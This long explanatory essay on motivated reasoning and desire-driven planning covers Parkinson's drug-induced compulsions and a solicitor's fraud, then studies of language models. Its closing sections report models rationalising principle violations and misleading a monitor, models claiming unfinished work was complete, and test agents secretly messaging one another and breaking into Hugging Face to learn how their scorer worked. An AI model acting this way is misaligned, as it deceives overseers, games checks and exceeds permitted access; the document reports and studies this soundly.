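The largest survey, known as DOMINION, is by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010). According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they chose 3,090 patients at random during clinic visits in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about gambling, sex, buying and binge eating. Of the patients taking an agonist, 17.1% had at least one disorder, compared with 6.9% of the others. *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* also gives the rates for each combination of drugs:

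| Treatment | Patients with at least one disorder |
|---|---|
| Agonist and levodopa | 17.7% |
| Agonist without levodopa | 14.0% |
| Levodopa alone | 7.2% |

A drug manufacturer supported the study but had no obvious interest in finding a high rate. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found much the same in Luxembourg, where 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients not on them reported a problem.

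In DOMINION, 17.1% of patients taking the drug had the disorder, compared with 6.9% of those not taking it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the drug caused about 60% of the cases among patients taking it, and the other 40% would have occurred anyway.

A survey of this kind misses people whose compulsions have ended or have yet to begin. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed patients for five years, and about 46% developed a disorder. This would correspond to roughly 12% of those still unaffected developing one each year. The cohort had 411 members, all of whom had fallen ill within the five years before the study began, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*. Many of them took dopamine agonists, so the 46% figure doesn't apply to Parkinson's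 patients in general.

The disorders were 4.2 times as common among people who had ever taken an agonist, though the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.8 to 10. They were also more common with higher doses and with longer treatment, but were not strongly associated with levodopa.

### Whether the drug is responsible

Parkinson's disease doesn't seem to cause these compulsions by itself. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* describes a study of 103 untreated patients in which 17.5% screened positive for an impulse control disorder, about the same as healthy people, and none met the full diagnostic criteria. That 17.5% isn't comparable with DOMINION's 17.1%, because screening questionnaires pick up much milder problems than diagnostic interviews do.

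People who take dopamine agonists for other conditions can develop the same compulsions. Doctors also prescribe the drugs for restless legs syndrome and prolactinoma, a tumour of the pituitary gland (Martins, Faria and colleagues, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, 2021). A woman with restless legs lost at least £30,000 gambling while taking one of these drugs, according to *'Arruinou minha vida'* (Correio Braziliense, 2026), a Portuguese version of a BBC report.

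The drug does not affect everyone equally. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those with compulsions were more likely to have had such problems earlier in life and to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill. In many patients, the drug may therefore strengthen an existing desire. This complicates the experiment, but a man who has controlled a mild interest in betting for thirty years still shows what happens when that interest suddenly becomes much stronger.

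Further evidence comes from Corvol and colleagues' cohort, in which the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists. But nobody assigned patients to stop, and a family that has just discovered the gambling may also take away the bank cards, so stopping the drug may not fully explain the improvement. Stopping can also be difficult because the tremor may return and patients may develop a withdrawal syndrome, which *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* lists among the drugs' important long-term harms.

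The outlook is worse for patients who remain on treatment. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson and RBD* (2019) found impulsive behaviours in 19.1% of patients with early Parkinson's, and in many of them the behaviours persisted or worsened. Mood and social support also affected severity, so the drug is not the only influence, even on susceptible patients.

### Patients who keep quiet

Concealment would be good evidence of planning, but clinical studies mostly measure whether patients told their doctors, and a patient can keep quiet without trying to hide anything. In *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease*, researchers sent questionnaires to 170 Swedish patients who had reported symptoms of these disorders to a national register. Only 49% had mentioned the problem as part of their clinical care, and only 14% said that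 anyone had asked about it. So at least 35% had raised it without being asked, and at least 37% had neither raised it nor been asked. Those who stayed silent may have felt ashamed, or they may not have thought to tell a neurologist about something like shopping.

Many patients don't connect the behaviour with their pills. The woman with restless legs told her clinic on a form that she had developed a gambling addiction. The same form listed her medication, but she says her doctor never linked the two. Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson's* reports that a quarter of patients on dopamine drugs had no recorded discussion of impulsive behaviour in the year before its 2025 audit.

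*Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* offers some evidence about whether patients hide their behaviour from their partners. Patients on agonists and their caregivers filled in the same questionnaires separately, and their answers showed no consistent difference. If patients commonly hid their behaviour from caregivers but were honest with researchers, they should have reported more of it than the caregivers did, whereas hiding it only from researchers should have led them to report less. The patients' total was slightly higher on one questionnaire, but that difference hardly suggests widespread secrecy.

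The comparison would miss a patient who deceived everyone, because neither questionnaire would show a compulsion. Couples with serious secrets may also be less willing to join such a study. The comparison still counts against the idea that people with these compulsions generally hide them.

### A solicitor who spent his clients' money

One English court case documents concealment in detail. A solicitor with his own practice near Manchester was taking pramipexole, an agonist, for Parkinson's. Between May 2011 and July 2013 he took £624,000 from clients, many of them elderly people with dementia whose money he had legal authority to manage. He spent much of it on sex and collectors' items. He pleaded guilty to 13 counts of fraud and received a four-year prison sentence.

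The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2016) quotes a medical report on his state of mind. He knew at the time that what he was doing was illegal. To explain his spending, he told his wife and colleagues that he had come into money. When he owed tax in January 2013, he paid it from a client's account because a loan would have involved too much bureaucracy. Throughout the two years, he kept making sound judgements in the rest of his work.

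Most of these details come from the man himself, after he had confessed and while he was awaiting sentence. He had a motive to present himself as ill, but his admissions about lying and knowing the law are fairly credible because they made him look more responsible for his actions.

The desire also conflicted with how he had lived until then, since he had practised for almost 30 years with a clean record. The sentencing judge thought it highly likely that the drugs had caused his compulsive behaviour and extravagance, because they were entirely out of character. But according to his family's account in *'My husband stole £600k for sex and antiques'*, by Titheradge and Burns of BBC News, he had already used webcam and sex-chat sites about once a week before his diagnosis. In the year after he started the pills, he made nearly 500 payments to them, or almost ten a week. Serious illness and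 trouble in the family may have contributed too.

His beliefs were not entirely accurate, because at first he told himself he was only borrowing the money. This excuse made the thefts easier to live with, but it doesn't explain how he carried them out. If he had really thought of the transfers as loans, he would not have needed to invent a windfall.

It is less clear how much professional skill the thefts required. His legal authority over clients' money gave him the opportunity, but the tribunal called the fraud unsophisticated. He moved large sums into his personal account, and this activity eventually looked suspicious enough to interest the police. His accountants would inevitably have found the losses anyway in a review due in the summer of 2013. He could hide the source of his money from people who trusted him, but he seems to have had no workable plan for that review.

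It is puzzling that he stole to pay the tax, because paying tax satisfies no compulsion. *Cautionary tale of the £600k, six year spending spree*, in Today's Wills and Probate, reports that his firm's accounts showed a profit of £164,000 for the previous year. If he had spent his own earnings on his compulsions, stealing to pay the tax still served them indirectly. Otherwise, the theft suggests that he had become more willing to steal in general, which would be a broader change than acquiring one strong desire.

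### The cases that become known

Titheradge and Burns describe this case as extreme. Someone who overeats or empties his own savings account does not end up in criminal court. This man did because he had access to other people's money, took a lot of it and got caught. Another patient with equally strong urges might have had no chance to steal, or might have been horrified by the idea.

Newspaper reports also favor dramatic cases. More than 250 people in Britain told the BBC about addictions they blamed on these drugs, including a police officer and a bank's director of risk. They came forward because they had suffered and had seen the coverage, so we can't use their stories to estimate how often affected patients lie or steal. Newspapers and clinical studies could also undercount deception, since both miss any patient who hides his gambling well enough.

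The surveys don't fill this gap because they count disorders, not the planning behind them. In DOMINION, 4.3% of patients had binge eating and 5.0% had a gambling problem. Binge eating may take little planning, and a man can gamble away his savings without hiding it from his wife. The solicitor's case therefore shows that sustained deception is possible in someone whose drug has probably intensified a desire, but not that it is typical.

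### Beliefs, restraint or desire

The medication might produce compulsions by changing what patients learn from wins and losses. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* (Clark and Dagher, 2014) describes an influential theory that dopamine signals the difference between the reward a person predicted and the reward they got. A drug that interferes with this signal could make patients learn too much from good results.

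Suppose a bet loses £10 nine times in ten and wins £60 the tenth time, so that it loses £3 on average. After each bet, a gambler adjusts his estimate of its value, *V*, by a small fraction of the gap between *V* and the result. If he uses the same fraction for wins and losses, *V* settles around −3. If the fraction is three times as large for wins, *V* settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

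3 × 0.1 × (60 − *V*) = 0.9 × (*V* + 10),

which gives *V* = 7.5. Experience has taught him that a losing bet is worth £7.50. This makes him rather like the misinformed gambler, although his estimate may be more of a feeling about the bet than a figure he would state.

*Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports that patients on medication learn better from positive feedback than from negative, and that patients off it do the opposite. When young patients who had never taken medication started treatment, they became better at learning from reward and worse at learning from punishment. But these patients had no addictive behaviours, so the change in learning is evidently not enough by itself to produce a compulsion.

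Faulty learning doesn't fully explain the pull of rewards either. In *Pavlovian bias in Parkinson's disease*, patients had to respond to some signals and hold back at others, and the experimenters told them beforehand what each response would earn. In two separate groups, the more impulsive patients still showed a stronger bias towards reward. They didn't have to learn the outcomes, so a mistaken estimate of the odds can't easily explain the bias. It could come from wanting the reward more or from being less able to hold back.

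A German guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, defines impulse control disorders as a failure to resist an impulse, temptation or drive. This wording suggests weak restraint, but it would also fit patients whose drives had grown stronger. An experiment described in the review of neuropsychological research gives some support for weaker resistance. Participants had to learn to withhold a response without any reward for doing so. Healthy people learned this quickly and Parkinson's patients without compulsions learned it eventually, but those with compulsions performed no better than chance.

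Weak restraint explains why someone places a bet when he sees a betting shop, but it doesn't explain the solicitor's two years of theft and his cover story well, because each transfer took several deliberate steps and gave him time to reconsider. A habit wouldn't explain the cover story either.

Short-sightedness might be a better explanation. Dawson, Ortelli and colleagues (2023), in *Motivational and myopic mechanisms underlying dopamine medication-induced impulsive-compulsive behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, treat it as a separate mechanism from increased motivation. In Ainslie's formula for delayed rewards, it would mean a higher discount rate, *k*. Suppose a purchase is worth 10 to a man now and exposure a year later would cost him 100. If *k* is 0.25 per month, the exposure counts as 100 / (1 + 0.25 × 12) = 25 today, and he doesn't buy. If the drug raises *k* to 1, it counts as 100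 / (1 + 1 × 12), or about 8, and he buys, even though he wants the object no more than before. This fits the solicitor's failure to prepare for the audit. However, a general loss of foresight should also have damaged his other work, and according to the medical report, his other work was not damaged.

The first evidence for increased desire comes from how patients weigh rewards. *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease and its relationship with dopamine state*, a meta-analysis of 55 studies, found that patients off their medication give markedly less weight to rewards when they compare options. Dopamine therefore seems to affect how much a reward counts in a decision, as well as what people learn about it. *Dopamine Replacement Therapy, Learning and Reward Prediction in Parkinson's Disease* explains how treatment could overshoot. Early in the disease, the pathways that control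 movement have lost much of their dopamine while those involved in reward are relatively intact, so a dose that corrects the movement pathways may give the reward pathways too much.

A general increase in the pull of rewards still doesn't alone explain why one patient gambles and another shops. In DOMINION, 13.6% of patients had at least one of the four disorders and 3.9% had two or more, so most of those affected had just one. This fits a desire for a particular thing better than a general loss of restraint. But the disorders probably share a cause, because only about 1.2% of patients would have had two or more if the disorders were unrelated. A drug that makes rewards in general more attractive would produce this pattern if each patient felt the effect most strongly for whatever he already liked, as the solicitor's earlier use of chat sites suggests.

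The data best fit the explanation that the drug makes rewards more attractive, partly by exaggerating what patients learn from them, and that these patients often have weak restraint too. Experiments have not cleanly separated these effects, and their relative importance may differ between patients. Mistaken beliefs about gains and losses might by themselves explain some of the gambling. They don't explain the solicitor's thefts, because he knew whose money it was and what his wife would think if she found out.

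## What the cases share and where they differ

The solicitor's thefts are the clearest example of commandeering in the eight bodies of evidence, but they are only one man's conduct. The table shows how each case scores on the five tests. "Not tested" means people in the studies had no real chance to pass or fail.

| Case | Conflict with other aims | Means change | General abilities used | Accurate beliefs about means | Persists and conceals | Strength of the evidence |
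|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical results and political statistics | Possible for medical results, unlikely for politics | Not tested | Little sign after replications | Not tested | Not tested | Good for a modest bias in judgement |
| Partisan views of the economy | Little sign | Not tested | Not tested | Unclear | No, since small rewards change many answers | Good that spending barely follows the answers, mixed on whether people mean them |
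| Cold water and self-handicapping | Yes for self-handicapping, unclear for cold water | Only within one simple choice | A little | Yes | Denial, perhaps sincere | Moderate |
| Money games | Unclear | No | Some foresight | Mostly | Rarely | Strong for avoiding information, moderate for planning |
| Debaters | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Persist, but openly | Good for a small shift in belief |
| Goals triggered by cues | No sign | Not tested | Perhaps | Not tested | Not shown | Weak |
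| Drug seeking | Often, in people | Yes | Yes, in people | Yes, about getting the drug | Persists, concealment not measured | Moderate, from rats, smokers and observation of users |
| Compulsions from Parkinson's medication | Likely | In one documented case | In the same case | Mostly, in the same case | Yes in that case, no sign that it is general | Strong that the drug contributes, one case for planning |

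The best-controlled experiments show the least planning, while the evidence for the most elaborate planning comes from observation and a court case. Experimenters can't randomly assign a heroin addiction as they can a commission, and a one-hour study is too short to capture a fraud that takes two years.

### Accurate about the means, mistaken about the rest

When people had to act to get what they wanted, they were mostly right about how to do it, and their mistakes were about other things. The students in the cold water misjudged their own motives, if their denials were sincere. The solicitor was mistaken about what he was entitled to do, telling himself that he was only borrowing. Some drinkers expect too much from the next drink. So both effects can occur in one person, whose desire distorts his beliefs about harm, permission or his own motives while he plans using accurate beliefs about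 prices, places and other people.

This division makes sense, because a heroin buyer suffers for a mistake about the means that same evening, but if he wrongly thinks he could stop next month, he still gets his heroin. Byrnes makes a similar point in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*. People seldom talk themselves into believing that they packed an umbrella, because if they are wrong they get wet and learn from it. Bias is much more common in politics, where a mistaken belief does no direct and immediate harm to the person who holds it.

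The speed and clarity of the penalty may matter more than whether a belief is about means. For a gambler who wants money, the chance of winning is a fact about the means, yet the misinformed gambler puts it at 15% instead of 5%. In 20 bets he will win once on average, not the three times he expects. But even if his chance were 15%, he would win at most once about 18% of the time, so he can easily blame the result on bad luck. A buyer who goes to the wrong street corner can't explain his failure that way.

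The pattern may also be partly a selection effect, because the long plans that get noticed are mostly those of people who were right about the means, at least for a while. A man who misjudges which bank statements his wife reads will soon be found out, and nobody will cite him as an example of skilful concealment.

None of the studies thoroughly checked both kinds of belief in the same people. Researchers could ask drug users to predict what a dose will cost tomorrow and how much they will take next month, then compare both predictions with what happens. If desire doesn't distort beliefs about means, the users should predict the price about right but underestimate how much they will take.

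### Long plans and lasting desires

Plans that last for weeks or longer appear only in the last two rows of the table, where the desires are strong and keep returning. We would expect this even if a weak desire could draw on all of a person's planning ability whenever it prevailed. Suppose a plan takes ten steps on ten different days, and the person may abandon it on any of them. If the desire has a 90% chance of prevailing each day, he will finish the plan about 35% of the time. If the chance is 60%, he will usually carry out a one-step plan but will finish the ten-step plan only about once in 165 attempts.

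So a long plan for something a person disowns is good evidence that he has a lasting desire for it, but we can't infer much from a short plan about whether the desire had less access to his abilities.

The studies can't separate the strength of a desire from the opportunity to act on it. The financial advisers had 15 cents at stake and a few minutes to earn it, whereas the solicitor had two years and legal control of other people's money. A strong desire doesn't always produce a plan, since binge eating may need very little planning. The debaters endorsed their goal but had only just been assigned it by lot, and they still planned well, so skilful planning doesn't require a long-held or overpowering desire.

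None of the cases involves a weak desire that someone disowns but has weeks to pursue. To study one, researchers could recruit people who have resolved to give up a phone game, have them install software that blocks it, and watch whether they look for ways to bypass the software.

### A short-sighted planner and a far-sighted one

*Why Motivated Reasoning?*, the LessWrong post about the man who plays a computer game past his bedtime, explains his excuses by supposing that the brain has two ways of evaluating plans. One is old, emotional and short-sighted. The other, which the post suggests evolved recently and is found mostly in humans, considers the long term, other people's reactions and what the person has learned about right and wrong.

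The short-sighted process searches for anything it can pass to the rest of the brain that will soon lead to good feelings. When far-sighted planning favors going to bed, the search produces one thought after another until one removes the objection to staying up, such as the thought that this turn of the game is a bad place to stop. A desire that does not control long-range planning therefore prevails through distortion. On this theory, motivated reasoning has no benefit of its own and is a side effect of far-sighted planning, which is too new for evolution to have removed its faults.

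The theory predicts that a person addicted to drugs will find an excuse before he buys them, and another when he learns to see through the first. Once an excuse has worked, he can use his far-sighted planning to raise the money and find a seller. That would explain why skilled planning occurs together with distorted beliefs about what is permissible. The theory also fits the case of the rats that solved puzzles for cocaine. They could get the reward within minutes, so they needed neither far-sighted planning nor an excuse.

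The solicitor at first told himself that he was borrowing, but he kept stealing after he had stopped telling himself this. Many addicted patients know the harm a drug does and sincerely intend to stop, yet still go and get it. Getting it can take hours, which is longer than a short-sighted process should be able to guide behavior on its own.

One reader of the post objected that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket even though the belief brings no short-term benefit. The theory can explain this if hope is itself pleasant, but then it can explain almost any welcome belief. It may also need more than two planners, because two short-sighted desires can conflict, as when a man wants another beer but is too lazy to fetch it.

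### Byrnes on thoughts that feel good

In a reply to the post, Byrnes argued that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, because a brain that plans by searching for thoughts that seem good will discover that it can deal with an unpleasant possibility by not thinking about it. He also doubted that this is recent or unique to humans, and asked how anyone could tell whether a mouse does it.

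Valence is his name for the signal by which the brain marks each thought as desirable or not. Thoughts marked as undesirable give way to others. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, he proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts.

Valence changes beliefs indirectly, by influencing where a person looks. A man who opens his wallet and finds it empty will believe that it is empty, however much he wants money, because the brain corrects its picture of the world to match sensory input. But in Byrnes's example, someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent searches for news stories about violent socialists, reads the top 50, and avoids thinking about what he is doing. He then sincerely believes that socialists are violent, because the evidence he has seen supports it.

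Desires influence planning through the same signal. If the thought of an outcome is appealing, the brain starts looking for ways to bring it about, whether or not the person approves of wanting it. *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self* gives the example of someone who is trying to quit smoking but thinks of a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag. He takes everything out, gets the cigarette and puts everything back. This plan has several steps, and the last would keep his father from noticing, yet he might say afterwards that he did it without thinking.

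Byrnes argues in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* that plans for disowned desires are usually short and simple like this one. The most powerful plans take account of how one's own mind works. The smoker could drive to a friend's house, knowing that the smell of smoke there would overcome his resolve. But working out that plan reminds him that he is trying to quit.

Suppose, for illustration, that the thought of a cigarette is worth 6 to him and the thought of himself giving in is worth −10. The plan to search the bag brings only the cigarette to mind, so it scores 6 and he does it. The plan to visit the friend brings both thoughts to mind, so it scores −4 and he drops it. A desire he identifies with does not carry this penalty, and Byrnes concludes that nearly all sophisticated planning serves such desires.

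The financial advisers fit this well, because those who planned to weaken their own scruples may have been quite comfortable with wanting the money.

In the drug cases, the theory predicts that contented users will plan at length, while users who want to stop will mostly act on quick plans when a chance arises. A user who wants to stop but finds a new way to get heroin every day is a problem for the theory. Perhaps he makes a series of short plans through the day, each starting when withdrawal makes him think of the drug. The solicitor is harder to explain this way, because his cover story had to keep matching his spending the whole time.

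Byrnes could answer that the solicitor's picture of himself had changed. A man who thinks he is borrowing doesn't have to think of himself as a thief, so the plan is less unpleasant to think about. On this extension of the theory, an excuse makes a disowned desire acceptable for long enough to plan properly. That would also explain why motivation distorts beliefs about what is permitted but not beliefs about how to get what one wants.

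However, the theory becomes circular if every long plan counts as proof that the person identified with the desire at the time. It needs a separate measure of what he identifies with, and asking him is not reliable. Byrnes thinks what people profess depends heavily on how it reflects on them, because speaking makes them consider how they will sound. A patient may sincerely say he wants to quit, although this wish has little influence on what he does when alone. People may also fail to notice their disowned planning, because on this theory noticing it tends to stop it.

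How people react when they fall short of a value they profess might be a better sign of whether they hold it. Byrnes expects someone who really holds the value to feel bad, deny the failure, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. A man who plans his drug use for weeks and shows none of these reactions probably doesn't mind wanting the drug. If he shows them throughout and keeps planning anyway, the near-monopoly is weaker than Byrnes thinks.

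### Alexander on learning not to look

The blogger Scott Alexander begins *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* with how people learn from results. Someone mauled on a trip to see lions becomes less likely to plan another. Vision can't work like this, because a brain that learned from the fright of seeing a lion would stop recognising lions. Alexander infers that rewards train the parts of the brain that choose actions, but not the parts that recognise things.

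Some activities fall between forming a belief and taking an action. A person who glimpses a yellowish blob has to turn his head to find out whether it is a lion. Turning his head is an action, so an unpleasant result could discourage it, even though its purpose is to learn something. Most people would probably look anyway, but people who think they are behind on their taxes often put off opening their budgeting software. Alexander speculates that thinking about taxes or politics partly uses brain regions that rewards can train. If so, motivated reasoning is ordinary reward learning misapplied to perception and belief.

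Readers disputed the starting point in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. One pointed out that a good learner considers what to do given that there is a lion, and running away then beats ignoring it. On this view, learning from reward should produce accurate beliefs. Others thought the cases differ because of how soon the consequences arrive, since a lion attacks at once but a tax authority may take years to act.

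Alexander replied with the example of a man who checks the price of his Bitcoin every day but never sells. A red arrow always makes him feel worse than a green one, and because he never sells, mistaking red for green would never do him any harm. He still sees a red arrow as red, though he can stop checking the price. This is a good argument that prompt penalties are not the only thing that keeps beliefs accurate. It suggests that the umbrella example is only part of the answer, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, who thinks the sight of the arrow corrects the belief directly.

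Gabriel, a commenter who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, suggested that a thought attracts attention in proportion to the probability that it is right multiplied by the value of what it would achieve. Suppose a drinker sees a 20% chance that he can have one drink and go home, which would be worth 10, and an 80% chance that he will drink all night, which is worth 1. The hopeful thought scores 2 and the realistic one 0.8, so he dwells on the hopeful one. But if he knows that the bar is shut, the thought of a drink there scores close to zero, however much he wants it, because it is almost certainly wrong. The formula therefore predicts the table's pattern of accuracy where the facts are plain and bias where they are doubtful.

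Skilled drug seeking is unsurprising on Alexander's account, because drugs are powerful rewards and rewards train actions. The account predicts that users will avoid unwelcome information more often than they misread it. For example, they may leave bank statements unopened but will still be able to recognise a dealer.

It barely addresses whether a person approves of what he wants, though, so it can't distinguish a contented user from one who has resolved to quit. It also struggles to explain patients who know exactly what a drug is doing to them, since that knowledge is unpleasant and rewards should have trained them to avoid it. Alexander could reply that these beliefs happen to depend on brain regions that rewards cannot train. But he suggests that novel subjects such as taxes may be assigned to regions more or less at random, so we can't predict which beliefs rewards will distort.

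### Whether the two effects differ only in degree

The blogger srconstantin (2020), in *tangled thinking 3*, defines motivated cognition as wanting to have certain beliefs, as opposed to wanting certain outcomes in the world, and then asks what "internal" and "external" mean here. The question is fair because in all three theories, steering one's own thoughts is a kind of action. The gamer tries out excuses until one works, and the man who dreads his taxes leaves the software closed. If so, the same mechanism produces both belief distortion and commandeering, and they differ in how far the planning extends beyond the person's own mind.

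Avoiding a thought can also serve a person's long-term interest rather than the desire. Ainslie's *Picoeconomics* (1992) describes a person who recalls that an activity is one of his impulsive ones and stops thinking about it at that point, because he might otherwise discover that it is available. Similarly, Alexander, who was on a diet, once tried not to look at the part of a friend's kitchen counter most likely to have brownies on it, but he glanced at the edge in case there were some.

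A difference of degree can still matter. Leaving a letter from the bank unopened takes no skill and works equally well for any letter, but hiding the letter from one's wife requires knowing what it says, when she comes home and where she never looks.

Of the three theories, Byrnes's predicts most clearly which desires will lead to the more demanding kind of plan. He says they are the desires a person identifies with, and the addicted patients who want to stop are the people most likely to prove him wrong.

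## Rationalised reasoning and narrow aims in language models

Psychologists usually have to guess what a person wanted before the reasoning began. With a language model, researchers can train in an aim, forbid the model to pursue it, and then read its chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. Words such as "want" and "believe" are shorthand here for regularities in what a model writes and does, and using them doesn't settle whether it experiences anything.

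### Training an aim and then forbidding it

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, separately for five aims. One aim was to comply with harmful requests. For each of the other four, the model advised people on a choice and earned rewards for always recommending the safe option, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the larger delayed one. The model wrote 16 responses to each request, and training pushed it towards the best of them and away from the worst. It usually reached the maximum reward within ten rounds.

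Howe and Carroll then gave each trained model about 60 new requests, along with written principles that told it to do the opposite of what it had learned. In all five settings, models with more training obeyed the principles less often and argued more that they were obeying them. One model, told to choose whatever brought the most long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff and wrote "I may not even need it in a year". Another defended writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people and so lead them to fight racism.

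The models rationalised both when training had favoured caution and when it had favoured risk, so a built-in preference for one or the other can't explain the rationalising. The researchers chose the aim, and the models' arguments matched it.

Howe and Carroll measured the slant by having a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers also rated 50 examples from one setting by hand. The researcher's and the model's scores matched in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. With the scale reduced to two categories, agreement corrected for chance was 0.80 out of 1, which would mean agreement on 90% of cases if both raters had put half in each category.

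The trend is more certain than its exact size, because each experiment was run only once, without margins of error. The main prompt for the four advice settings also encouraged rationalising. It told the model to say which answer it thought correct before working through the principles, so the model had a position to defend. When the prompt just told it to follow the principles, the model did so more often, but in most settings its compliance still declined with training.

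### Signs inside the model before it writes

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for rationalisation in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a label in the formatting that marked one choice as correct. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, and excluded responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

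The models rarely switched to an answer that nobody had suggested. They would have done so often if adding any extra text had merely made their answers less stable, so random variation doesn't explain the switches.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, which are programs that predict a model's behaviour from its activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes scored between 65% and 82% at predicting which responses would be motivated. The score is how often a probe correctly ranks a motivated response above an unmotivated one, so guessing would score 50%.

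They also set a harder task, distinguishing motivated responses from those in which the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Probes applied before the model began reasoning did about as well as a separate language model that had read all of the reasoning, and probes applied afterwards did better than that separate model.

In one of the models, a probe could identify the hinted answer 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end. In the middle, its accuracy fell almost to chance (25%). The model seems to have returned to the hint when it had to answer, though it may have kept the hint through the middle in a form the probe couldn't detect.

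A hint is not a desire, however, and following one can be good reasoning. Suppose a model gives answer A a 40% chance, B 30%, and C and D 15% each. An expert who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to pick any of the wrong answers, says B. The chance that B is right is now

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.1) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 75%.

A model that switches to B has reasoned well, and its only fault is leaving the expert out of its explanation. Kunda's critics objected to the early experiments on people in the same way.

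The objection doesn't fit all the results. A label marking one choice as correct should be strong evidence, yet Mirtaheri and Belkin found that it influenced the models least. The most effective hint was the earlier answer attributed to the model, which gives it little information it couldn't work out itself. But that prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning, which it could take as an instruction to defend the answer.

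### Rationalised text without a distorted belief

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning is motivated if it is slanted towards a conclusion fixed in advance, and a chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. Motivated reasoning would be belief distortion only if the slanted argument really guided the model. The model might instead settle on an answer in some other way and write the argument to go with it.

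The early signals the probes detected make the second possibility more plausible, but they don't establish it. We can often predict which side a partisan will take before he has read the evidence, and he may still need to read it selectively to persuade himself.

The models that broke their principles were also doing much of what the prompt asked. It told them to go through the principles one by one, and training had made them favour a particular answer. The easiest way to get from the principles to that answer was to write an excuse. Debaters write the same kind of justification for their assigned side before they believe any of it.

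It is also hard to say which belief the training would have distorted. The prompt stated both options in the choice between money now and more money later. The model that took the immediate payoff disputed what the principles required of it, much as the solicitor told himself he was borrowing.

A better test would be to ask the trained model to judge someone else's answer. If it objected to the same violations it justifies in its own answers, it would still have an accurate understanding of the principles, and the distortion would be limited to the text of its justifications.

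Howe and Carroll ran a related test with an untrained copy of the same Llama model as a monitor. The copy sometimes correctly judged that an answer broke the principles, but approved the same answer after also reading the reasoning. The number of such cases rose with training in all five settings. The larger Gemini model was misled by no more than 2 answers in 60. The Llama copy had not been trained to favour any of these outcomes, so its mistakes came from gullibility rather than motivation. Since the reasoning misled a model with the trained model's original abilities, the trained model could have misled itself too, although nobody has shown that it did.

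Another way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large jobs, the models often skipped the harder parts and reported that they had finished. But when he asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically said at once that they hadn't. Either they had the accurate answer all along or the question prompted them to check. The same uncertainty arose with partisans who were paid for correct answers.

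The post attributes this behaviour to motivated reasoning and a jumble of drives and rules of thumb, and its author doubts that the models have a coherent hidden goal. The post reports only his own experience with unusually hard tasks. He thought it about 70% likely that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence of commandeering in AI systems comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and some of them broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI finding out why. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

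Each agent was a copy of a model working by itself on a computer for hours or days. It had to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. According to the instructions, an agent was allowed to use only one specified weakness and would fail if it got in any other way. The test designers estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

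Many agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper that introduced the test, and concluded from it that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any proof obtained by the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how this scorer worked.

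In an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer. About 60 mainly wanted to understand it, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

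The agents used a wide range of abilities to pursue a narrow aim. They divided up the work, recruited newcomers, set rules for sharing equipment and designed experiments. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, the group adopted a way of proving who had written a message. Some agents persuaded others to volunteer for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own runs but might help everyone else.

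### Skilled planning around a false belief

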